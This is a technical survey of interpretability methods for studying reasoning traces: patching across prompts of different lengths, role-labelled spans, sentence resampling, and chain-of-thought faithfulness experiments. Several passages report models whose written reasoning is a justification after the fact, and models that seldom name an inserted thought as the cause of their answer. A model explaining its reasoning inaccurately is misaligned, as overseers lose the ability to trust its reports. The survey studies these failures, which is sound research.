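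Coarser comparisons of circuits can mislead. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Such a test would make circuits look more alike and more complete, partly because it restores connections they were missing.

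Whether a mechanistic claim holds after a change of wording also depends on how specific the claim is. Early in the training of Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 mainly carried the subject's number, but the one in layer 13 later took over, while accuracy stayed high. It was true throughout that the model carries the subject's number to the verb, but not that a particular head does so. A change of wording could likewise change the parts involved while leaving the general description correct.

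Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would help predict where an intervention will work. It would also make "the model uses one circuit for this task" true by definition, so the definition can't settle whether a mechanism found on one template extends to the problem people had in mind.

For the problem about the red light, a finding from the original wording is likely to hold when "box" becomes "crate", and probably when some padding is added. It is less certain to hold when the colour is moved to the front, because the model could then choose a box as it reads instead of afterwards. Whether it holds for the version about drivers who have to stop is harder to predict from these experiments, because the experiments reworded problems without leaving out a premise for the model to supply from its own knowledge.

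## Intervening when the tokens do not line up

Adding a detail to a problem or leaving out a premise usually changes its length, so a patch has no matching position to copy from. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* takes the simplest approach and drops such prompts, so its patching results provide no evidence of how a model handles a missing word. Other researchers match positions approximately, compare units larger than tokens, or edit the text instead of the activations.

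### Truncation and interpolation

The crudest method is to copy the clean activations at every position up to the length of the shorter prompt and ignore the rest. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) does this to study how well Qwen3 follows instructions. It then lets the model write a complete answer, removes the thinking, and uses a program to check whether the answer obeys the instruction in question. This check works on answers of any length, so the two answers don't have to line up.

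Prompts truncated to the same length can still be misaligned. Patching before the first difference changes nothing, and after a difference that changes the length, patching puts every state at the wrong token. Truncation is therefore sound only if the prompts differ in words with the same number of tokens, or if the extra tokens come at the end.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses a more careful method for its offers of delayed rewards. Each prompt has labelled sections, such as SITUATION, TASK and CONSTRAINT, and a program finds these labels in both prompts. It also finds the option labels, amounts and times. Between two such anchors, it matches positions in proportion. If p lies between anchors a and b in one prompt, and the same anchors are at a′ and b′ in the other, the matching position is

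p′ = a′ + (p − a) × (b′ − a′) / (b − a), rounded to a whole token.

If the anchors are at positions 20 and 24 in one prompt and 20 and 26 in the other, position 22 in the first maps to position 23 in the second, because each is halfway between its anchors. A mistake in one section can't spread to the next, but within a section the formula matches tokens by relative position, whatever the words are. Position 22 in the first prompt might hold a number, while position 23 in the second holds the word "months".

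Patching one token away from the right position can produce a much smaller effect. *What's in a Name?* patched the drug name in prompts for the medical model Meditron3. The largest effect was 0.1764 at the last token of the name, 0.0858 at the one before it and 0.0035 at the first. The reward study avoided the problem for the residual stream by patching only the last token before the model's choice. Patching the residual stream at every position would have been uninformative, because it replaces everything that later layers receive and so reproduces the clean answer.

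### Labelling spans by their role

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) starts from a different problem, which is that automatic searches for circuits usually add up an edge's scores over all positions and then include the edge everywhere or nowhere. Suppose an edge scores +8 at one position and −7 at another. Its total is 1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 2 at a single position. Adding up scores can also rank an edge too high. An edge that scores 3 at each of ten positions totals 30 and outranks one that scores 20 at the only position where it matters.

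To measure the first error, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on a name-completion task in two ways, one that let positive and negative scores cancel across positions and one that did not. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, while lists made with a single method on different subsets of the data differed in only 3.9%. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. Ignoring positions therefore changes which edges rank highest much more than changing the examples does.

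Haklay and colleagues score each edge separately at each position. They also score the connections that attention makes between positions, through the query at the current token and the keys and values at earlier ones. If the prompts follow a fixed template, a researcher can average these scores over prompts position by position. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans and label every span by its role. They treat "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague" in another prompt as the same position because both are the subject.

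The score of an edge e between two spans is

g(e) = average over prompts x of the sum of gₓ(e′),

where the sum covers every token-level edge e′ between those two spans in prompt x. Suppose an edge runs from the subject to the last token. If it scores 0.6 at "war" in one prompt, and 0.1 at "Black" and 0.4 at "Plague" in another, its span-level score is (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55. The formula no longer shows that "Plague" contributed more than "Black", and scores of opposite sign can still cancel within a span.

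Haklay and colleagues tested this on three tasks, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it:

- **Years.** GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.
- **Names.** GPT-2 small and Llama-3 8B complete a sentence about two people with the right name.
- **Pronouns.** Llama-3 8B reads sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them" and says whom "she" refers to. The researchers kept only the prompts that the model got wrong because of a gender stereotype.

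On all three tasks, circuits with positions gave the same answer as the full model at much smaller sizes than circuits without them. On the years task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Part of this difference arises because a circuit without positions has to include each edge at every token. The years task also uses prompts of identical length, so its result supports tracking positions but does not test whether spans can replace exact alignment. The names and pronouns tasks are better evidence for that.

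The choice of spans affects the circuit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the spans and labeled the prompts. For the years task, it put all four digits of the first year into one span. When it was also told which tokens most affected the model's output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as human designers had done. This split suits the task because the answer depends on comparing the last two digits. Small circuits were less faithful with the single span than with the split. A program can reject labels that are out of order or leave tokens uncovered, but it can't easily detect labels that pass these checks and are still wrong.

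All prompts must have the same spans in the same order. In the earlier red-light problem, prompts that state the colour before the rule could not share a set of spans with prompts that state it afterwards. Spans align different examples with each other, but each token-level score still compares a prompt with its corrupted partner at the same position, so swapping "war" for "Black Plague" within a pair would misalign the tokens that follow. For the pronouns, Haklay and colleagues replaced activations with averages instead of values from a partner prompt, which avoids pairing but gives a less specific contrast.

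### Replacing the response with padding

When a model writes an open-ended response, there may be no corrupted partner. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, makes one from padding, or filler tokens without content. One task is to judge statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", which is false because Cazorla plays soccer. The model first processes the question followed by enough padding to match the length of its real response. It then processes the real response, with activations from the padded run replacing the originals. An edge is important if replacing its activations disturbs the model's predictions.

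A response has many tokens, so a single logit difference is not enough. Sun describes two ways to extend the measure. The first adds up the change in the model's prediction at each token, assuming that all earlier tokens were as expected. The second compares the probabilities of whole responses, which captures how an early change would alter later words, but it takes more compute because it requires averaging over many possible continuations.

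Padding solves the length problem for any text, but the padded run differs from the original in many ways at once. The response about Cazorla contains a fact about the player, a fact about touchdowns, a conclusion and ordinary English grammar, and the padded run lacks all of them. An edge that only helps the model produce grammatical sentences could therefore score as highly as one that connects Cazorla with soccer. Like random noise, padding may also put the model into an unfamiliar state.

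Sun used the method to test whether a chain of thought makes a model's circuit more consistent. Sun split the sports questions at random into five groups and compared how the circuits from different groups ranked the edges. The rankings agreed significantly more with a chain of thought than without one, in both Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B. As Sun acknowledges, random groups are not really different subtasks, so this comparison measures how much the circuit varies with the sample. A chain of thought is also much longer than a one-word answer, and averaging over more tokens could make the rankings steadier even if the model's method were no more consistent.

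### Grouping a written solution by part of speech

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) compares a run that contains a chain of thought with one that goes straight to the answer. Almost no tokens line up between the two runs, so both prompts include a worked example that leads the model to write "The answer is" before its result. Every patch targets the token after this phrase.

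The experiment used Qwen2.5 0.5B and 32 arithmetic word problems. For each token of the written solution, the researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time to the target position in the direct-answer run. Results for individual tokens were noisy, so they averaged them over all tokens with the same part of speech, such as nouns or numbers. Testing one token position took about 30 seconds, so a 60-token solution would take about half an hour.

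No single head moved the output much. Dura and colleagues therefore took the three best heads for each part of speech and patched them all together. They measured how far the resulting probabilities were from those of the chain-of-thought run, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. They also measured recovery, using the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival, with heads selected separately for each measure. These were the averages:

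| Activations copied into the direct-answer run | Distance from the chain-of-thought run | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 | 0 |
| From the same problem | 0.2415 | 0.1780 |
| From another problem | 0.2594 | 0.0962 |
| Random | 0.4018 | −0.0032 |

The random activations brought the output no closer to the chain-of-thought run, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the heads arbitrarily. But the control had fewer chances to succeed, because each head received only one random activation, while the real activations offered a choice of several parts of speech per head. The researchers also chose the best heads on the same problem they used for the test. Testing those heads on new problems would remove the advantage this selection gave the real activations.

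Activations from other problems reduced the distance by nearly nine tenths as much as activations from the same problem, although they came from a solution with different numbers. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads carry partly reusable support for reasoning. However, much of the shift could concern the form of the answer. The two prompts also contain different worked examples, so the runs differ in more than the presence of a chain of thought.

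They also set the selected heads to zero while the model wrote its solutions. Accuracy fell from 65.63% to 0%, compared with 37.50% when they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads. Zeroing heads selected for their response to random activations lowered accuracy almost as much, to 12.50% or 28.12% depending on the measure. The method may therefore select heads that are easily disturbed as well as heads that support reasoning. The test used only 32 problems, so the gap between 0% and 12.50% is four answers.

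Parts of speech are easy to assign but correspond poorly to the steps of a calculation. In "5 − 2 = 3", all three numbers belong to the same class, so the average mixes the operands with the result. It also mixes numbers from the first step with numbers from the last. Dura and colleagues suggest using arithmetic labels instead, which would bring the method closer to role-labelled spans.

### Resampling a sentence

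A researcher can avoid matching positions by changing what the model has written and letting it continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with whole sentences in *Thought Anchors*. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace, averaging 144 sentences per trace.

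To measure the importance of a sentence S, they follow four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before S and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with some sentence T.
2. Discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S, judged by a numerical measure of similarity.
3. Keep S and let the model continue another 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and grows as they move apart:

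importance of S = KL(answers when a different T replaces S ‖ answers when S stays).

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first gets 20, by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations with a certain sentence and in 30% without it, and otherwise answers 20. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

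Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt had higher importance than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations. An older measure stops the model after each sentence, forces it to answer at once, and records how much the answers change. Calculations mattered most by that measure. The two rankings are compatible because a plan can determine which calculation the model will do, while the calculation supplies the number needed for an immediate answer.

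Resampling can underrate necessary steps. If the model nearly always writes "5 × 4 = 20" at a certain point, few of the resampled continuations differ in meaning, and the score depends on those few. If they do the calculation two sentences later instead, the score is close to 0 even though the answer depends on the calculation. A low score means the outcome doesn't depend on writing the step at that point.

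Resampling locates influence in the text, not in particular layers or heads, because a new sentence changes the input to all of them at once. If two models wrote the same traces with the same probabilities, their resampling scores would be identical, even if one kept a running total in its activations and the other reread the total from its earlier text. We therefore can't tell from the scores which mechanism a model uses.

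Bogdan and colleagues also studied the network's internals in two ways. First, they found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones about planning, doubt or checking. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones. Second, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but only weakly, at 0.20 on average. For sentences fewer than five apart, the correlation was 0.34. Strong agreement was unlikely because blocking attention removes only the direct effect of a sentence, while resampling also changes everything the model writes next. Blocking every head in every layer also doesn't show which components carry the effect.

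### Inserting a thought

Researchers can also write the replacement text themselves. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each question had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted a thought into the reasoning trace telling the model to leave that item out, for a reason that was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (propagandists have misused Einstein's name). The table gives the percentage of answers that still included the item.

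| Model | No inserted thought | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The question was the same in every condition, so the inserted text caused the change. But the inserted thought nearly states the answer. The experiment shows that these models can follow an explicit decision in their traces, which is weaker than showing that they depend on the ordinary steps they write themselves. A control with an irrelevant thought of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the interruption.

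The instruction's location also mattered. In a small case study, a model attributed an instruction in the user's message to the user, but treated the same instruction in its trace as its own decision. Models' explanations did not reliably identify the cause. When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, Qwen3-8B mentioned the extreme reason in 1.0% of cases and the plausible one in 14.2%. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 17.9% and 70.9%.

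### Precision and range

Methods that accept more varied text generally give less precise information about the network:

| Method | Alignment needed | Precision | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact alignment | Every token | One component at one token | Fixed templates |
| Truncation | Every token up to the shorter length | One component over the whole prompt | Prompts that differ only at the end |
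| Interpolation | Labels in the same order | One component at roughly one token | Prompts with labelled sections |
| Role-labelled spans | Spans in the same order, and aligned pairs | One connection between two spans | Sentences with a shared structure |
| Padding | Equal length, which the padding provides | One connection over the whole response | Any response |
| Part of speech | A fixed phrase before the answer | A set of heads and a class of words | Short written solutions |
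| Resampling | None | One sentence, no component | Long reasoning traces |
| Inserted thoughts | None | One inserted passage, no component | Traces that a researcher can edit |

Unstated premises are a particular problem for methods that match positions. In the red-light problem about drivers who have to stop, no token expresses that red means stop. Role-labelled spans could match "the light is red" and "drivers have to stop" as the same part of the rule, but they can't provide a span for a fact that isn't in the prompt. If the model writes the missing premise in its reasoning, a researcher can resample that sentence and see whether the answer changes. If the model supplies the premise without writing it down, there is no sentence to resample, and the researcher has to look for the premise in the activations.

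## From generated steps to free-form reasoning

When a model reasons in its own words, the experimenter no longer decides which steps the trace contains. Take the problem "Mia buys a dozen eggs, uses 5 in a cake and sells the rest for $2 each. How much do her customers pay in total?" A program could produce the generated trace below, and a reasoning model might write something like the free-form trace.

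| Trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Generated | A dozen = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. 7 × 2 = 14. Answer: 14. |
| Free-form | That should be $14. Let me check. She has 12 eggs and uses 5, so she has 8 left. Wait, 12 minus 5 is 7. So they pay $14. Yes, $14. |

If an experimenter changes the 7 in the generated trace to a 6 and lets the model continue, the answer should become 12. The free-form trace makes such a test harder in five ways:

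| Difference | Where it occurs | Effect on an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Restated answer | "14" appears three times | Changing one copy leaves two others for the model to read |
| Repeated step | The trace subtracts 5 from 12 twice | Changing the first result may do nothing, because the second replaces it |
| Backtracking | The trace gives 8 and then withdraws it | A probe for the number of eggs left should find 8 at one point and 7 at another |
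| Skipped step | The trace never mentions 7 × 2 | No token holds this step, so there is nothing to edit |
| Background knowledge | No sentence explains that a dozen is 12 | The fact comes from the model's weights, so editing the trace can't change it |

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the answer depends on its steps in the way the steps suggest. If editing a step in a generated trace doesn't change the answer, that is a sign of unfaithfulness. In a free-form trace, the same result could also mean that the experimenter edited only one of several copies of the step, or edited a step that the model had already abandoned.

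### When the answer is fixed in a generated trace

A model could work out the answer while reading the problem and then write steps that lead up to it. Kudo and colleagues tested for this with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where the written steps give B = 5 and then A = 6. Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, the best probe identified B in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. Probe accuracy exceeded 90% for both values only after the model had started writing, and eight other models showed the same pattern.

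Some problems contained a third equation that the answer didn't require. Probes recovered its value in at most 43.7% of cases, and Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may avoid computing what it doesn't need. But before the trace began, probes recovered B in only 47.7% of cases in these problems, although the answer did require it. Probe accuracy for the two values diverged only once the model wrote one of them down and not the other.

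The researchers then kept the written text fixed and patched in states from a different problem, one equation at a time and four layers at once. Patching the trace could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, but patching the problem statement had little effect. Within the trace, a patch worked only in the equation the model was completing or in the latest equation that gave the information needed to complete it. If free-form reasoning works the same way, patching an early copy of a restated value will do nothing, even if the model depends on that value.

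The format also makes the problem statement look less important than it might be in other formats. The trace repeats every equation before solving it, so the model always has a recent copy to work from. Without this repetition, the model would have to look back at the problem.

An experimenter can also replace a value in the text and calculate what should follow. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They replaced one intermediate value with a random number and compared the model's output with that of a program that continued from that number. In one multiplication they changed a carry from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451, matching the program's result. The earlier experiment with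 replaced automaton states did not include a comparison with a calculated result.

These replacements worked less often in multiplication than in grids. The most common cause of failure was the model taking a shortcut. For example, when it multiplied 7967 by 1 and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9, it adjusted the next digit but then copied 7967 as the product. The grid test may also be easier to pass. Each cell's total is its own number plus the larger of the totals above and to the left. If those totals are 9 and 7, changing the 7 to a 5 shouldn't change the cell's total, so a model that ignored the edit would also pass.

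Zhu and colleagues also trained models on traces with the words removed, leaving only numbers and symbols, and these models did about as well as those trained on full traces. The words in a generated trace may therefore have very little effect. But in the trace about the eggs, "Wait" indicates which of two numbers to keep.

### Word problems and distilled reasoning models

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, moved a little closer to prose. They used PrOntoQA, which asks for deductions about invented categories ("All zumpus are impus"), and GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems in words. They corrupted one step of a trace, deleted everything after it, and measured how much of the model's confidence in the right answer disappeared:

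decay = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|.

The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. Each margin is also divided by a constant for the model, which cancels out here. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the decay is 75. A negative decay means the corruption made the model more confident.

| Model | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
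| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models depended more on their traces in GSM8K than in PrOntoQA, even though GSM8K is worded more naturally. Dependence on the trace therefore doesn't simply weaken as problems get closer to ordinary language. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, PrOntoQA has only two possible answers, while GSM8K has many.

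Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that its trace is a justification after the fact. The corruption itself could also cause the negative score. It changes a sentence such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the word "No" might make a model more likely to answer "False" whatever the argument. Separate results for true and false answers would test this.

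They also report that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and then fades. Their figures fit this only loosely, since on PrOntoQA the peak came at the last of 16 steps in two of the three models. The position of the corruption also determines how much text the researchers deleted, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the amount deleted.

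Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested Llama-3.1 8B on GSM8K. The model solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain of thought and 8.7% when the prompt asked for the number alone. The researchers copied the hidden state of one token in the chain of thought into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. For 99.5% of problems, including nearly all those where the chain of thought was wrong, at least one such patch led to the right answer. They conclude that the hidden state of a single token can contain enough information to solve the problem.

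But a solution of 150 tokens allows 2,400 attempts across 16 layers, and one success is enough to count. Individual patches worked 20% to 31% of the time, depending on the depth. The model's output after patching also suggests a different explanation. When a patch led it to write out a full solution, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it wrote only a number.

In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears. The original solution calculated 145% of 200 as 29. Patching in a state from the word "find" made the model start again. This time it calculated 45% of 200 as 90, added that to 200 to get 290 pears, and reached the correct total of 490. The patch may have carried little more than a tendency to write out steps, which the direct-answer prompt had suppressed. This would also explain why states from the first quarter of a solution worked more often (33.6%) than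 states from the last quarter (22.0%), although the last quarter should contain more of the answer.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random ones of the same size. Only 20.7% of these patches still worked, so most of the effect depends on what the state contains. States from another problem's solution would be a more informative control, because they could carry the tendency to reason but not the right numbers. Dura and colleagues did this in their part-of-speech experiment, and activations from other problems had much of the same effect.

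*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied free-form traces from three small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On competition mathematics, these models were about 10% more accurate with their reasoning than when the researchers inserted a statement that the thinking was finished. The attention of some heads in the middle layers moved along the trace as the model wrote its answer, often stopping near "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had switched from one attempt to another.

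One of these traces shows how hard free-form reasoning can be to interpret. The problem was to write 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) in the form Ar² + Br + C, and the correct answer is 6r² − 4r − 24. The model got 0r³ + 6r² − 4r and answered 6r² − 4r. It then wrote "Wait", compared this with the required form, decided that "C is 0" and confirmed the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues found a head that attended strongly from "C is 0" to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0. They infer that the model confused the constant with the r³ term. But the −24 was already missing from the expression before that remark, so the model could have correctly read C as 0 from an expression that was already wrong. Restoring the −24 to that expression and letting the model continue would help distinguish the two explanations.

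For patching, the researchers returned to a controlled task. One prompt asks "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and its partner asks about a hexagon. The models wrote their own traces for both prompts. Because the traces differed in length and ending, the researchers padded them to the same length, standardised the endings and inserted a phrase stating the answer at the same position in each.

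In the paper's main example, copying the state of the answer in that phrase moved the output by up to about half the gap between the two runs. A shift of half the gap would leave the model undecided if each run favoured its own answer equally strongly. The paper describes the direction of the patch in two incompatible ways, so it is unclear whether the result concerns sufficiency or necessity. The effect was larger when the inserted phrase used the same formatting tag as the final answer, which suggests that part of it comes from the model copying whatever followed that tag earlier. The experiment supports the claim that these models can use an answer stated in the trace, but it doesn't show how they use the reasoning that leads to one.

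### Reading the answer from the last line

Traces in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 18". In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how much this line affects experiments in which researchers corrupt a trace and then ask the model for the answer. Corrupting the last third of the trace lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered it by 4 points. Without this comparison, the first result would look like evidence that the last steps of the calculation matter most.

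Another experiment varied the steps and the final line separately. These were the percentages of correct answers:

| Steps | Final line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The final line mattered far more than the steps, but correct steps still protected the model from a wrong final line in more than a third of cases.

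Larger models followed a wrong final line less often. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in all 200 problems, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in 30% of cases and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. But the two larger models received a weaker version of the wrong line, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

Both Qwen models in the table were reading finished traces. Garcia also found that when models write their own traces, they rarely settle on their final answer early. A model may therefore need the steps to produce an answer but not use them once the answer is written.

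This could also affect the GSM8K scores that Ye and colleagues report. A complete trace contains the result of the last calculation, and deleting everything after a corrupted step removes it. Some of the lost confidence may come from the missing result rather than the corruption.

### Difficulty and the problems a study leaves out

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also corrupted one step and deleted the rest, but let the model continue writing. In Gemma-2 9B, the corruption led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, and 40.9% on the harder reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The model's ordinary accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

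Ye and colleagues found a larger effect than the 3.9% figure on the same model and benchmark, with a corrupted step removing 61.5% of the model's margin. A smaller margin doesn't always change the answer, but the main reason for the difference is probably that their model had to answer at once, while a model that can keep writing can redo the calculation. What the experiment lets a model do next therefore partly determines whether it depends on a particular step.

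Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators in GSM8K but inserted misleading statements in the other two sets. To separate difficulty from the type of corruption, they ran the missing combinations. This table gives the percentage of cases in which the error carried through to the answer:

| Corruption | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
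| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They attribute 98.8% of the explained variation across all their data to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of corruption. This understates the effect of corruption type, which is 46 points on the harder arithmetic. Their analysis adds the factors one at a time, so the shares can depend on the order.

Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence that difficulty matters, because the format and the corruptions stay the same. Errors carried through in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. The automatic labels for BIG-Bench Hard are less reliable. In a random sample, two human annotators put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The annotators' rate is still higher than the rates they found for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

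Differences in difficulty can easily distort a comparison between generated and free-form reasoning. If editing the steps has little effect on short generated sums but a large effect on long mathematical proofs, the cause may be that the proofs are harder. A model may depend just as much on generated steps when the sums are hard enough.

Jia and Mu kept only problems that the model had solved, as did Ye and colleagues. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* gives the effect of such a filter as

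gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where C is 1 if the model solves the original problem and A is 1 if it gives the right answer after an edit. The gap is the average of A among solved problems minus its average among all problems. It is positive if the model tends to succeed or fail at both.

GLM-5.3 gave the right answer after the edit on 50.7% of 1,000 generated arithmetic problems. On the 51.5% of problems it had solved in their original form, it was right after the edit 58.1% of the time, 7.4 points above its overall rate, so it was right on about 43% of those it had failed. For three other models, the same gap was between 1.6 and 6.0 points, and only the largest of these was statistically significant. Differences in the number of editable operations accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap.

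The edit in this experiment changed the problem rather than the model's own trace, and the model received the edited version as a separate prompt. A is therefore accuracy on a second, closely related problem. The result clearly shows that the filter shifts a score, but the size of the shift may differ in experiments that edit a written trace.

### A serial problem in words

Dependence on a written chain carries over from symbols to words in at least one case. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces a model's chain with filler, the model has only a fixed number of passes to process the problem, so it can't exceed the ceiling on long enough inputs.

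In the main version of this theory, the accuracy ceiling for parity is 100%, because counting solves it. For tracking even permutations of five objects, the ceiling is the 1.7% expected from guessing among the 60 possible states. Small transformers trained on the permutation task solved every length up to 128 with their chains, but scored between 1.5% and 1.9% when filler replaced the chains.

He and colleagues then put the same problem into words for Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The prompt lists 60 orientations of an object and the effect of each rotation on every orientation, then gives a series of rotations to apply. Reasoning in its own words, Qwen3-32B named the right final orientation in 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% with eight. With filler or no chain, no model scored above 3% for any number of rotations.

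However, the theory may not explain this result. The models did just as badly without a chain on two related tasks whose ceiling is 100%. A single pass can also handle four rotations, since a trained transformer with only four layers could track about 30. The Qwen3 models probably failed because they had never learned to do these lookups in one pass.

The same researchers edited free-form chains on competition mathematics. Erasing the chain and forcing an immediate answer lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points, while shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. A shuffled chain still contains the sentence with the answer, so the small effect of shuffling doesn't show that the order of the steps hardly matters.

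Cutting chains short supported the same explanation. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, Qwen3-32B got 33.3% right when given only the first half of its chain, and 38.3% of these first halves already contained the answer. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60.0% and 68.3%. The effect Garcia found with a fixed final line therefore also seems to occur in chains that models write freely.

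### Measured differences and stated limits

None of these researchers ran the same intervention on a generated and a free-form trace of the same problem. He et al. changed the models and the style of the chain along with the wording. Garcia came closest to a controlled comparison by removing only the answer line and measuring the difference. The papers state several other limits but do not test them, and the last column suggests possible tests.

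| Source | Stated limit | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | It is harder to tell which tokens hold intermediate values in general tasks | Have several people mark these tokens, then compare edits to marked and unmarked ones |
| Ye and colleagues | Free-form chains would need a different division into steps | Divide the same chains by sentence and by paragraph, and see whether the most influential part moves |
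| Zhang and colleagues | Results on controlled pairs may not extend to unconstrained inputs | Patch answers that already occur in the models' own traces, without inserting a phrase |
| *Correctness Conditioning* | Most problems in natural language have no single checkable answer after an edit | Use word problems in which the edit changes only a quantity |

These limits are reasons for caution, but not evidence that findings from generated traces fail on free-form ones. Testing on free-form traces could show that some findings hold.

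### Whether the tools change the mechanism

Researchers at Brown University have raised a more basic objection, that the tools alter the mechanism under study. If an edit makes a model do something it would never otherwise do, the result describes only the edited model.

Some of the experiments above make this a serious concern. In one version of the test, Garcia replaced the answer line with the sentence "Let me verify this computation", and Qwen 2.5-7B gave the answer with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems. The patches by Mehrafarin and colleagues often made a model start reasoning when it would otherwise have answered at once.

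One reply is to vary the size of the edit. Jia and Mu changed numbers by one, doubled them, or doubled them and added three. Within each task, the share of errors that carried through differed by at most 4 percentage points across these edits. If the disturbance itself were causing the errors, larger edits should have caused more of them.

An output that matches a precise prediction is also hard to explain as damage. A model merely confused by a false carry would be unlikely to write 59471, the one number that follows from it. The probes that Kudo and colleagues used don't change the model's computation, and their results also support the patching finding that the model works out its answer while writing.

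These replies are convincing for individual edits, but they don't address the format of the trace. The format is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so comparing the runs can't reveal its effect. Kudo and colleagues gave each model three worked examples that showed which steps to write and in what order. They also tried 50 randomly generated examples, and the answer became readable at the same stage. But a model that has just read worked examples may imitate a procedure it wouldn't otherwise use. A researcher could test this by giving the model the same problems without examples and looking for the same intermediate values in whatever it writes.
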